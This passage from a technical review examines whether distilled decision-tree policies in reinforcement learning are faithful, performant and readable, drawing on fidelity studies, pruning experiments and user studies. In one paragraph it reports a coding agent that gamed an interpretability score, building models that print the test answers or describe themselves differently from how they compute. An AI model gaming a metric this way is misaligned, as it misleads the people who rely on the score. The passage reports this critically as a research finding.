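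The experiment shows that LINT responds to useless code, as leaf counts do, but not that it would rank an oblique tree against a longer ordinary tree as people would. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard and warn that a language model may draw on more knowledge of a game than the intended readers have. The scores also depend on which language model is used. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a current one might explain some of the contest programs that GPT-4 could not, even though people would find them just as hard to read.

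Two studies from 2026 develop the idea of using a language model as a test reader, though neither examines policies. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the printed form of a model that predicts a number, then asks for either the output for a given input or the input that would produce a given output. The printed model's score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly, so any model that can be printed can be scored. On 157 questions, an ordinary linear equation scored 0.69, a type of decision tree with eight leaves scored 0.66, and TabPFN, a large neural network, scored 0.17.

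Changing the language model that answers the questions made only a moderate difference, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between the scores. But Singh and colleagues want models that AI agents can read, and they say it is unclear how well the score reflects human understanding. They also used the score as a target, which Bashir and colleagues had advised against for LINT. A coding agent designed new models to raise the score, and some of these print the answers to the 43 questions used during development. Others print a simplified equation but calculate their predictions with a more precise one, so a model can score highly even when its printed description differs from how it makes predictions.

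Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models may not need an explanation to predict a classifier's outputs. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, half of which were right and half wrong, so always answering with the true category would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. Explanations improved the scores little. Hiding the category names stopped the models from predicting outputs this way, but the best "explanation" was then one that merely revealed the names.

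A test with tree policies could fail in the same way. A language model that can already balance a pole will predict a push towards the side the pole leans to, with or without the tree. Bashir and colleagues guarded against this by asking GPT-4 to write a MicroRTS policy from a description of the map alone. That policy's game results matched those of the original in 42% of cases, compared with 84% when GPT-4 had the explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. For cart-pole, the equivalent cases would be those in the narrow band described in the first section, where a pole that leans slightly right but is turning left gets a push to the left. General knowledge gives the wrong answer there, so a correct prediction is better evidence that the reader used the tree.

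## Whether the tree matches the controller, and what a smaller tree costs in reward

When a distilled tree replaces the network it imitates, the main question is how much less reward the tree earns. If the network keeps running and the tree only explains it, a reader can follow the tree correctly and still mispredict the network's next action. How often that happens depends on the tree's fidelity, which is the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

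### Fidelity depends on the states compared

The definition of fidelity does not specify which states to compare, and researchers choose differently. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses 20,000 recorded states that were not used to fit the trees. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead covers the state space with a grid of ten values per feature. Cart-pole has four features, so its grid has 10,000 states, probably including many that a competent controller never reaches.

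A tree used to explain a running network needs high fidelity on the states the network visits, weighted by how often they occur, because readers will ask about those states. If the tree instead replaces the network, its own actions affect which states it reaches, so agreement on the network's states can be a misleading measure of how well it will perform.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for every step along its route, and an episode lasts 100 steps. At step 10 it has to turn left at a junction. The network turns left and gets a return of 100. Tree A chooses the same action as the network everywhere on the route except at the junction, where it drives straight on into a dead end. The network would reverse out, but tree A was not trained on data from the dead end and pushes against the wall for the remaining 90 steps. Tree B follows the whole route but switches on a lamp on 30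 steps where the network leaves it off, and the lamp has no effect.

| | Fidelity on the network's states | Fidelity on the tree's own states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 99% | 9% | 9 |
| Tree B | 70% | 70% | 100 |

Tree A makes only one mistake on the route, but it does so in a critical state, and the network would have avoided every state that follows. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, describe this as a shift in the data, because even a small imitation error changes which states the tree reaches. Their method fits the tree to an estimate of the return and concentrates on disastrous actions in critical states. They report higher returns than plain imitation and policies more consistent with the network's.

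Fidelity was also a poor guide to return in some experiments. On MsPacman, Qian and Zhao fitted a logistic regression that agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. On RoadRunner, another Atari game, one of their trees agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. Both models were fitted to very few states, 36 for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner, all chosen near the boundaries between actions. In the later ReShap method, Qian and colleagues fit the tree to every state the network visits in 1,000 episodes.

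Cart-pole shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary trees of every depth from 2 to 9 except 3 reached the maximum return of 200, and their agreement with the network hardly changed with depth.

Even a tree that earns the same return as the controller may behave differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps, as did the network it was trained to imitate. But the network adjusts the force smoothly, while the tree switches rapidly between pushing one way and the other. Reading the tree would therefore give the wrong idea of how the network balances the pole, and using the tree to control a real machine might wear out the motor.

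### A good controller that explains its teacher badly

A study of a simulated power grid shows how far the two uses of a tree can diverge. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads by switching connections at 14 substations, with 219 possible actions. They then distilled the network into a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, using only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

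The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. When the tree controlled the grid, its mean reward was 23.3% higher than the network's. It kept the grid going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, versus 37 for the network. A random forest of 100 trees agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states but had practically the same reward as the single tree.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network did worse partly because it still picked its actions at random, weighted by probability, while the tree always takes the same action in the same situation. If so, the network might catch up by always taking its most probable action. They also found that the tree briefly pushed one line to over 120% of its limit in an episode it completed, so a high reward doesn't rule out a smaller safety margin.

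The tree is a doubtful explanation of the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each policy relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values. The network relied mostly on line loads, especially the load on line 11. The tree relied mostly on which elements were connected to which busbar (a shared connection point in a substation), especially the connection of element 8. If line 11 approaches its limit while all the connections stay the same, a reader of the tree may well predict no change of action just when the network is about to switch something. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, but the tree's root test also concerns element 8.

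One safeguard is to withhold the explanation whenever the tree and the network disagree. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), which uses a language model to explain an agent's behaviour from a distilled tree, does this, as does *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). In the earlier paper, agreement for six policies ranged from 83% to 100% over 5,000 episodes. The lower figures arose partly because the tree has no memory. For the policy with the lowest agreement, users would get no explanation in about one state in six, and those may be the states that puzzle them most. The safeguard also doesn't help when the tree picks the network's action for a different reason, as the power-grid tree often seems to do.

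### Pruning a tree by running it

If the tree itself will be the controller, a designer can prune it as long as the return stays high enough. Ringer and Tokic test three pruning methods in a preprint that is still under revision. All three start from a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves and, after each cut, merge sibling leaves that give the same action.

Max-depth pruning cuts off everything below a chosen depth and replaces each lost branch with a leaf for its most common action. Max-impurity pruning looks at how mixed the actions under a node are, measured as

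impurity = 1 − sum over actions of (share of that action)²

If the network pushes left in 95% of the recorded states under a node and right in 5%, the impurity is 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0025 = 0.095. The method turns nodes with low impurity into leaves, so here the tree would push left in all of these states, including the 5% where the network pushes right. Like fidelity, impurity weights all states equally, and the 5% could include the robot's junction.

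The third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), uses state visitation and checks the return after each cut:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and compare its mean return with the lowest acceptable value.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the cut and count the visits again. If it is too low, restore the nodes, halve the batch and try each half separately.
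5. When only nodes that failed earlier remain, try those again. Stop when no removal passes.

The lowest acceptable return is

min(max(previous return − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Take an original return of 200, a Δ of 10 and a floor of 160 (all invented). The first cut must then leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 191, the next one may go down to 181, and further cuts may continue down to 160. If a cut happens to raise the return to 220, the next one still needs only 190.

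The check protects rarely visited nodes that the tree needs, but only if the need arises during the test runs. Suppose a branch handles an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. The chance of seeing it in 100 test episodes is about 1%. If it doesn't occur, the branch is among the first that DACP removes, and the return in those tests doesn't change. DACP also doesn't check whether the pruned tree agrees with the network, so the tree needs a new fidelity measurement before anyone uses it as an explanation.

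### Returns before and after pruning

Even before pruning, the cost of replacing a network with a tree varied widely between tasks. These are some of the mean returns that Ringer and Tokic report:

| Task | Network | Tree of up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
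| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running and walking robots. Ringer and Tokic think 1,024 leaves are probably too few for these tasks. The Walker2d tree meets their threshold of 1,500 for solving the task, though its return is less than half the network's. On LunarLander, the tree did better than its teacher network, which they tentatively attribute to overfitting in the network.

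Pruning gave an uneven sequence on LunarLanderContinuous, where the engines have adjustable thrust. These are some of the trees that DACP produced along the way:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
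| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree did much better than the 116-leaf tree it was pruned from. Readers who saw results for only the 116-leaf tree would conclude that pruning greatly reduces reward, while those who saw only the 32-leaf tree would conclude that it reduces reward only slightly.

The spreads, presumably standard deviations across episodes, range from about 40% of the mean at 1,024 leaves to about 119% at 116 leaves. If each mean came from 100 episodes, the gap between 116 and 32 leaves would be more than three times its standard error, and the gap between 32 and 31 leaves only about twice. Picking the best of many trees by measured return also selects partly for luck, so a designer should publish the whole sequence of trees with their spreads and test the chosen tree again on new episodes. The 116-leaf tree's mean of 138 with a spread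 of 164 also suggests that it lands well in some episodes and crashes in others.

On cart-pole, DACP's last pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. Vos and Verwer's tree needed only four leaves. Pruning removes tests but doesn't adjust the thresholds of those that remain, so a pruned tree can stay larger than one trained at a small size from the start.

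### Whether a smaller tree must perform worse

Raising the limit on a tree's size can't lower the best achievable return, because every tree with 16 leaves is also allowed under a limit of 32. Once the limit is high enough to allow an optimal policy, raising it further can't improve that return. Measured returns can still fall as trees grow, because training doesn't always find the best tree.

Xiong and colleagues' SPOT method searches for the best tree of a fixed depth. When they increased the depth from 3 to 4, the normalised return rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in a game where a tiger chases an antelope, but fell from 0.996 to 0.978 on a wireless network task called wlan0. The best tree of depth 4 can't be worse than the best of depth 3, so the search on wlan0 must have failed to find it within the one-hour limit. Xiong and colleagues compare their trees with those from OMDT, the earlier exact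 method, so these figures don't show how much reward a tree loses relative to a neural network.

Vos and Verwer do make that comparison, in 17 environments with at most 16 leaves per tree. They count four in which one of their two tree methods beat both neural networks. Judging by the published means, these are cart-pole, an 8-by-8 frozen lake, a computer-network task and a simple logic task called Xor. In all four, the lead is no larger than the bigger of the two standard errors (493.75 against 492.62 on cart-pole, for example), so it is safer to call them ties. The best tree and the best network have equal means in two other environments. The network leads in the remaining 11, sometimes barely (0.64 against 0.62 on the largest frozen lake) and sometimes clearly (599 against 444 on the harder cart-pole task).

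Trees with more leaves recover some of the lost reward. In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer kept the best of six training runs at each size. They found near-optimal trees with 8 leaves for the smallest frozen lake and 16 for Pendulum. For the harder cart-pole task, their text gives 64 leaves, while a figure caption and their short conference version give 128. A designer who trains only once at a given size may get a worse tree.

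Imitation can also cause part of the measured loss in reward. Suppose a network follows an intricate route that earns a reward of 100 and needs 20 leaves to represent, while a simpler route earns 95 and needs three. A four-leaf tree that imitates the network may copy fragments of the intricate route and get lost, whereas one trained on the reward itself can take the simpler route. Xiong and colleagues give this as a reason for optimising small trees directly, since the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network.

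Small trees can match networks on some tasks with few, meaningful features. The large gaps at 1,024 leaves for the running and walking robots come from only one distillation method, so another method might produce a better tree of the same size.

### An optimal tree for every maze

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a shallow tree can earn the maximum reward in one family of tasks. These tasks are mazes with k rectangular obstacles in d dimensions, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward. For any such maze, some tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) always takes a shortest route to the goal. The O means "up to a constant factor", so in two dimensions the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

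The construction for two dimensions works as follows:

1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, and they cross at points that Mansour and colleagues call corners.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every corner. A standard route-finding algorithm can do this because some shortest route always runs from corner to corner.
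3. Let the top of the tree find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal lines.
4. For each of the rectangle's four corners, add the distance from the agent to the corner and the stored distance from there to the goal. Three tests find the smallest sum, and the leaf sends the agent to that corner.

The tests in step 4 are oblique. Suppose the rectangle runs from 0 to 10 in x and from 0 to 6 in y. The corner at (0, 0) is 20 steps from the goal, and the corner at (10, 6) is 12 steps from it. The test between them is

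x + y + 20 ≤ (10 − x) + (6 − y) + 12

which simplifies to x + y ≤ 4. An agent at (1, 2) should head for (0, 0), for a total of 23 steps instead of 25.

A reader can calculate this test easily, and the numbers 20 and 12 have a clear meaning, unlike the network outputs in the MsPacman tree. But the tree doesn't show why one corner is 20 steps from the goal and the other is 12. The route-finding algorithm computed those distances before the tree existed, and to check them, a reader has to solve the maze again.

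Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, and their bound doesn't limit the number of leaves. Ten obstacles give up to 21 lines in each direction and 484 rectangles, including those at the outer edge. Finding the right rectangle and corner takes about 13 tests. With 100 obstacles, this takes only about 19 tests, but there are 40,804 rectangles, and each rectangle outside the obstacles has at least one leaf. A person could follow one decision through such a tree but could not take in the whole tree. The bound also weakens quickly as the dimension d grows, since 2^d is 1,024 for d = 10.

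The theorem shows that a tree with short paths can act optimally in mazes of low dimension. This is much weaker evidence that the tree is readable, because a shallow tree is easy to read only if its tests are simple. If a test could contain any calculation, the single test "Is the network's output 'left'?" would be enough to copy any network with two actions. Requiring linear tests rules this out, but each comparison between corners still relies on two distances that the reader has to accept without checking.

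## Whether size predicts understanding: experiments with classification trees and rules

The claim in papers on tree policies that people understand smaller trees better comes from research on classification trees. These have the same structure as tree policies, but their leaves hold class labels such as "mammal" or "bird" instead of actions. Experiments partly support the claim. People take longer to answer a question when the path to the answer is longer, and they rate trees with more leaves as harder to understand, but the evidence that they also make more mistakes is weak.

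### A survey about animals

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia up to 98 questions online. Fifty-two finished the survey: 26 students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 experts with a doctorate in data mining, and seven other computer specialists with little or no experience of classification trees. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes by properties such as feathers, fins and milk. The researchers chose animals because everyone knows them, so differences in subject knowledge would not distort the results.

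In four of the tasks, respondents had to use a tree that they saw on the screen:

| Task | What the respondent had to work out | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | The class that the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Which properties would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to give a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
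| Discover | Which property is unusual for a class, such as not flying for birds | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Respondents had to get a practice question right before each task. Piltaver and colleagues also varied the order of questions within each task, so that growing experience would not favour particular trees.

The trees differed in their number of leaves and in their branching factor, which is the number of branches at each test (two in a binary tree). The questions differed in what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer. In the eight-force policies from the section on counting, a reader looking for the force at x = 0.5 needs one test in the rule list and three in the balanced tree. At x = 7.5, the reader needs seven tests in the rule list and still three in the balanced tree. Question depth can therefore differ between questions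 about the same tree, even though the tree's leaf count and overall depth are fixed.

### Longer paths cost time, but errors are harder to predict

Question depth had the strongest effect of the three. In the classify task, Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed by one step in depth but involved the same number of leaves and the same branching factor. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. In the explain task, deeper questions took longer partly because respondents had to click once for each level of depth.

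More leaves also made answers slower and questions harder, but the effect was weaker and depended on the question. If the answer was close to the root, the rest of the tree hardly mattered. The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, where respondents had to look at several branches. This fits Lipton's distinction between tracing one output and grasping the whole model. Path length is the better guide to how easily people can trace one output, and the number of leaves becomes more important as a question involves more of the tree.

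Neither variable had a clear effect on whether people answered correctly. In the classify task, the share of correct answers stayed the same at every question depth. In the other three tasks it fell as depth increased, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Tree size may still affect errors. Respondents classified almost every animal correctly, so the survey could have detected a difference only if larger trees caused many more mistakes. The discover task left more room for mistakes, but it had only eight questions about four trees. Piltaver and colleagues suggest that more respondents would clarify the trend.

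The differences between groups of respondents were easier to see. Experts got 96% of the explain questions right and students 83%. In the discover task, the figures were 89% and 64%. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. A tree's leaf count is the same for every reader, so it can't explain the 25-percentage-point gap in the discover task between experts and students looking at the same trees.

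Respondents also took longer and made more mistakes when a statement in the validate task contained a negation, and this effect was greater than that of question depth, number of leaves or branching factor. This could be relevant to rule lists, because a late rule applies only if all the earlier conditions are false. That connection is only a guess, though, because the negations in the survey were in the statements, not in the trees.

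### Which counts agree with people's ratings

Respondents also rated 11 trees on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult. Piltaver and colleagues calculated how strongly the average rating of each tree correlated with different measures, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Sum of branching factors on each path, weighted by the share of animals that take it | 0.94 |
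| Same sum, with every path weighted equally | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Sum of the depths of all leaves | 0.74 |
| Tree depth | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

The difference the survey found between leaf count and node count doesn't matter for binary tree policies, because in a binary tree one count determines the other. The difference must come from the trees with more than two branches per test.

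The measure with a correlation of 0.94 is closely related to expected path length. In a binary tree, each test on a path adds 2 to the sum. If the weights are the shares of cases that take each path, the measure equals twice the average number of tests per case. The balanced eight-force tree scores 6 and the rule list 8.75 if the controller uses all forces equally often. The correlation is some evidence that expected path length tracks how difficult a tree looks to people. It doesn't show whether expected path length is a better or worse measure than the number of leaves, because a difference of 0.03 in correlation is too small to interpret with 11 trees.

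Support for limits on tree depth is much weaker. The correlation for tree depth was 0.57, but with 11 trees it would have to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Piltaver and colleagues also showed respondents two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible, the average answer was 0.15. The few respondents with more than a slight preference were split about evenly. A depth limit such as the 3 or 7 in the policy papers may therefore make a tree easier to understand mainly because it loosely limits the number of leaves.

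Other pairs produced clearer preferences on the same scale:

| Preferred tree | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical drawing | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for properties and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Ordered layout | Random layout | 0.56 |

Replacing meaningful feature names with meaningless ones bothered people nearly as much as going from 4 leaves to 10. A small tree that tests features with names such as F13 and F7 can therefore lose much of the benefit of being small. People also preferred other formats to plain text, which is a problem for work on policies because Kohler and colleagues translate every policy into Python text before they measure it. Ringer and Tokic, however, provide a way to draw their trees.

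Each row compares a single pair of trees and reports respondents' opinions, not their measured performance. Respondents had also used the graphical style throughout the survey, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them towards it.

### Small trees that made sense

Piltaver and colleagues built their smallest trees by hand around recognisable groups of animals, because pruning produced trees that looked unnatural and might have biased the answers. Their finding that small trees are easier to understand therefore comes from small trees that made sense to people. Many policy papers produce small trees by pruning or by limiting the number of leaves, without checking whether the result looks sensible. An eight-leaf policy that groups unrelated situations may be harder to understand than the survey suggests.

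None of the trees in the survey was large either. The average rating never reached "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalising to larger trees, so their results can't show at what size trees become unreadable. Vos and Verwer's limit of 16 leaves is slightly beyond the survey's range, and Ringer and Tokic's starting trees of up to 1,024 leaves are far beyond it.

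### The same rules in a different format

Presentation can make a policy easier or harder to understand even when the number of rules stays the same. Huysmans and colleagues compared several formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to a summary by Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues measured accuracy, answering time and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables.

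A decision table lists combinations of conditions together with their outcomes. In a single-hit table, the kind that did best, every case matches exactly one entry. The braking policy from the section on path length looks like this:

| Alarm on? | Fast? | Wet? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Brake |
| No | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Coast |
| No | No | Any | Coast |

The table has one row for each of the four leaves in the smaller braking tree and gives the same action as the tree in every state. It has as many rules as the tree, but it lets a reader compare all the conditions for one feature by looking down a column. The experiment shows that the format of rules affects how well people use them, and a count of rules doesn't measure format. It also weakens the common assumption that a tree is the most readable way to write a set of rules. Because the experiment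 compared formats, it can't show that fewer rules are easier to understand.

The participants' lack of experience limits how far this result applies. Piltaver and colleagues found that trained people use trees faster and more accurately than students do, so engineers who work with trees every day might not benefit as much from a table. The models that Huysmans and colleagues used also had only two classes, whereas a controller may choose among many actions.

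### Plausible rules and understood rules

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) are often cited in the debate about size, but in support of different conclusions. According to Piltaver and colleagues, 50 students in that study compared pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The students judged trees more understandable than rules, but their judgements don't show that they could use the trees more accurately.

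Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, presents their results on size as evidence against the usual assumptions about understandability. But the sentence he quotes reports that, in some cases at least, understandability correlates negatively with a model's size or complexity. Taken literally, this supports the usual assumption that larger models are less understandable, so it can't count as evidence that people understand larger models better. Piltaver and colleagues also read the result literally and cite it in support of their own finding.

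Fürnkranz's talk points to a better reason to doubt that shorter rules always look better to people. He connects how understandable rules are with known errors of judgement, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two statements more likely than one of the statements alone. The combination can't be more likely, because it is true only when both statements are, but a detailed description can seem more convincing if the details fit together.

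Consider two rules for cart-pole:

- If the pole leans left, push left.
- If the pole leans left and is turning further left, push left.

A reader may find the second rule more plausible because it describes a pole that is clearly about to fall. The first rule is easier to apply and covers more states. It also correctly predicts the output of the collapsed cart-pole tree when the pole leans left but is already swinging back, a case the second rule doesn't cover.

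A rule is plausible to someone who accepts it as a good reason for the action. Someone understands a rule, in the sense that matters for simulatability, if they can work out when it applies and what the controller will then do. Either can occur without the other. An engineer may correctly trace a rule that she finds implausible, or approve a longer rule without noticing which states it leaves out. Any preference for longer rules would therefore be evidence about what people find convincing, not evidence that longer rules help them predict a controller.

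The same caution applies to ratings that favour short trees. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, the number of leaves predicted the ratings almost perfectly but had little measurable effect on whether people answered correctly, so people can find a ten-leaf tree harder and still read it correctly.

A more demanding test is whether people can apply the rules without looking at them. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues used decision trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. Extra rules convey more knowledge but can overload the learner, so they looked for the subset of rules that teaches people best. People's comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree. The smallest tree isn't necessarily the best for teaching, because too few rules would leave out cases that the learner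 needs to recognise.

### What the policy papers cite

Recent papers on tree policies greatly overstate the evidence from people. Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, and cite Freitas (2014) and Lipton, but neither source is a human-subject study of policies. Freitas's article is labelled a position paper in its title, and Piltaver and colleagues describe its approach as expert judgement. Lipton's is a conceptual essay in which he denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable.

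Ringer and Tokic also cite Freitas to support their doubt, mentioned in the section on counting, that leaf counts are a sufficient measure. This is reasonable, because Freitas makes an argument and they cite it as one. They acknowledge at the end of their paper that only controlled user studies could establish whether their leaf counts reflect human understanding.

Kohler and colleagues claim that user studies have established that decision trees are more interpretable than linear models, oblique trees and neural networks. They cite four works: Freitas (2014), Freitas and colleagues (2010), Verbeke and colleagues (2011), and *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* by Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011). Kohler and colleagues don't describe the participants, tasks or results of any of these works.

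The title of the last work, by Martens and colleagues, suggests a user study, but the abstract mentions no experiment with people. The paper proposes a framework for judging models by their accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability. It reviews existing measures of the first two and introduces a new measure of the third, which it applies to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. Piltaver and colleagues list the work among those that measure a model's complexity, in contrast to their own survey of users. That list doesn't rule out a user study, since it also includes Allahyari and Lavesson, who measured complexity and surveyed students. Still, neither description supports citing Martens and colleagues as a user study. The reference to Verbeke and colleagues shouldn't count as experimental evidence either, unless someone can point to an experiment in it.

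The wording of the claim has become stronger over time. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues cited Freitas (2014) and Martens and colleagues only for the statement that researchers consider trees and rules the most comprehensible models. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues cited the same two works as user studies that had established such a ranking.

Kohler and colleagues also relied on these "user studies" to validate running time as a measure of interpretability. If the cited works contain no such experiments, the validation shows only that running time matches a widely held opinion. For the effect of tree size, they cite Lavrač (1999), an article on data-mining techniques in medicine, though the survey by Piltaver and colleagues would have been a more direct source.

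The main claims about tree size and format have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A longer path takes people longer to follow | Timed answers in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues |
| People find trees with fewer leaves easier | Ratings and comparisons in the same survey, for trees of 3 to 11 leaves |
| People make fewer mistakes with fewer leaves | No significant effect in the same survey, which had little power to detect one |
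| Shallower trees are easier if the number of leaves is the same | One comparison, with no clear preference |
| Trees are easier than rules | Students' opinions, collected by Allahyari and Lavesson |
| Trees are easier than decision tables | An experiment by Huysmans and colleagues favours tables |
| Trees are easier than neural networks | Repetition in the policy papers, with citations that don't establish it |
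| A tree with 16, 64 or 1,024 leaves is still readable | No experiment cited for any of these limits |

People can probably still trace a small tree more easily than a large neural network, since the network requires far more arithmetic. It is less obvious whether a tree with hundreds of leaves is easier to trace than a network with a few units. Piltaver and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues, and Allahyari and Lavesson all studied trees, rules or tables, not networks.

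### From one label to a controller that keeps acting

Some of these results should carry over to tree policies. Finding the action for a given state is the same task as finding the class of a given animal, with an action at the leaf instead of a label. Longer paths should therefore slow readers in both cases. For a tree policy, the explain task would be to say what would have to change for the cart to brake instead of coasting, and the validate task would be to check a statement such as "the cart always brakes when the alarm is on". A reader can answer all of these questions from the tree alone, without knowing what happens after the action.

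The numbers may still differ for controllers, because control tasks usually involve different kinds of features. Fifteen of the sixteen animal properties were yes-or-no questions, and the other was the number of legs. A controller often tests the same continuous feature several times, as the eight-force rule list does. A reader of that list can find x = 7.5 among the ordered thresholds without checking every rule from the top, so question depth may overstate the effort. In other trees, comparing a measured value with several close thresholds may take longer than checking a yes-or-no property. Piltaver and colleagues recommend repeating their study in fields with many numerical features.

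Small delays and error rates matter much more when a reader has to trace many decisions. At the survey's average of 17.8 seconds per classification, tracing all 500 steps of a cart-pole episode would take about two and a half hours. At an error rate of 2.4%, the reader would make about 12 mistakes. If every step were equally difficult and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting 30 steps in a row right would be only about 48%. A tree with two tests per path would probably be faster and safer to trace than the average tree in the survey, but nearly perfect accuracy on single cases can still be inadequate for an episode. Kohler and colleagues likewise suggest that the need to read a policy repeatedly may be a key difference between interpretability in reinforcement learning and in supervised learning.

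The effect of a mistake depends on the reader's task. An auditor checking a recorded episode sees the true state at every step, so one wrong answer doesn't affect the next. Someone predicting an episode from its first state has to work out each new state from the action they just predicted. If they predict a push to the left where the controller pushes right, every later prediction starts from the wrong state. No experiment with single animals can measure how mistakes carry forward in this way, because classifying one animal doesn't change the next.

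Knowledge of the subject also helps readers less in judging a single action than in judging a single label. Most people would notice if a tree classified a sparrow as a fish. But whether a push to the left is a mistake depends on how the cart and pole respond over the following steps, so a reader can trace the action correctly without knowing whether it was a good one.

Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top of a tree, where people can reach them with few tests. For a classifier, a designer can estimate how common each case is from a fixed set of data. But a controller's actions help determine which states are common, so changing the tree can change which paths ought to be short. The designer would have to run the new tree and count the visits to each state again to know whether the reordering had helped.

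## Experiments in which people work out a policy's next action

In the policy version of the animal survey's classify task, participants get a state and a written policy and say which action the policy selects. Researchers can compare each answer with the policy's output, record how long the answer took, and ask participants to rate the policy.

The amount of work depends on the format. The first section traced a cart-pole state with position 0.036, velocity −0.089, angle −0.056 and angular velocity −0.063. With the one-test version of the tree, a participant only has to see that the angle is below zero to answer "push left". Qian and colleagues also fitted an equation to a cart-pole agent:

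0.508 + 0.892 × position + 5.57 × velocity + 38.7 × angle + 5.94 × angular velocity

For the same state, the equation gives about −2.50. Rounding to the nearest valid action, as they do with their other equations, gives action 0, "push left", which is the same answer as the tree's. The equation takes four multiplications with decimals to get there, while the tree takes one comparison.

Three of the papers on tree policies asked people about written policies, though only two of them asked for predictions:

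| Study | Participants | Policies shown | Task | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | A tree, a rule list and a simplified network for cart-pole | Predict the action in five states with each | Predictions, times and ratings |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | One tree for MsPacman | Predict the action in four states | Predictions, times and a trust rating |
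| Kohler and colleagues | 19 machine-learning practitioners | Four policies for Pong | Rate each policy | Ratings only |

### A tree, a rule list and a simplified network

In the study by Silva and colleagues, each of the 15 participants used all three formats. After making five predictions with a format, they rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree).

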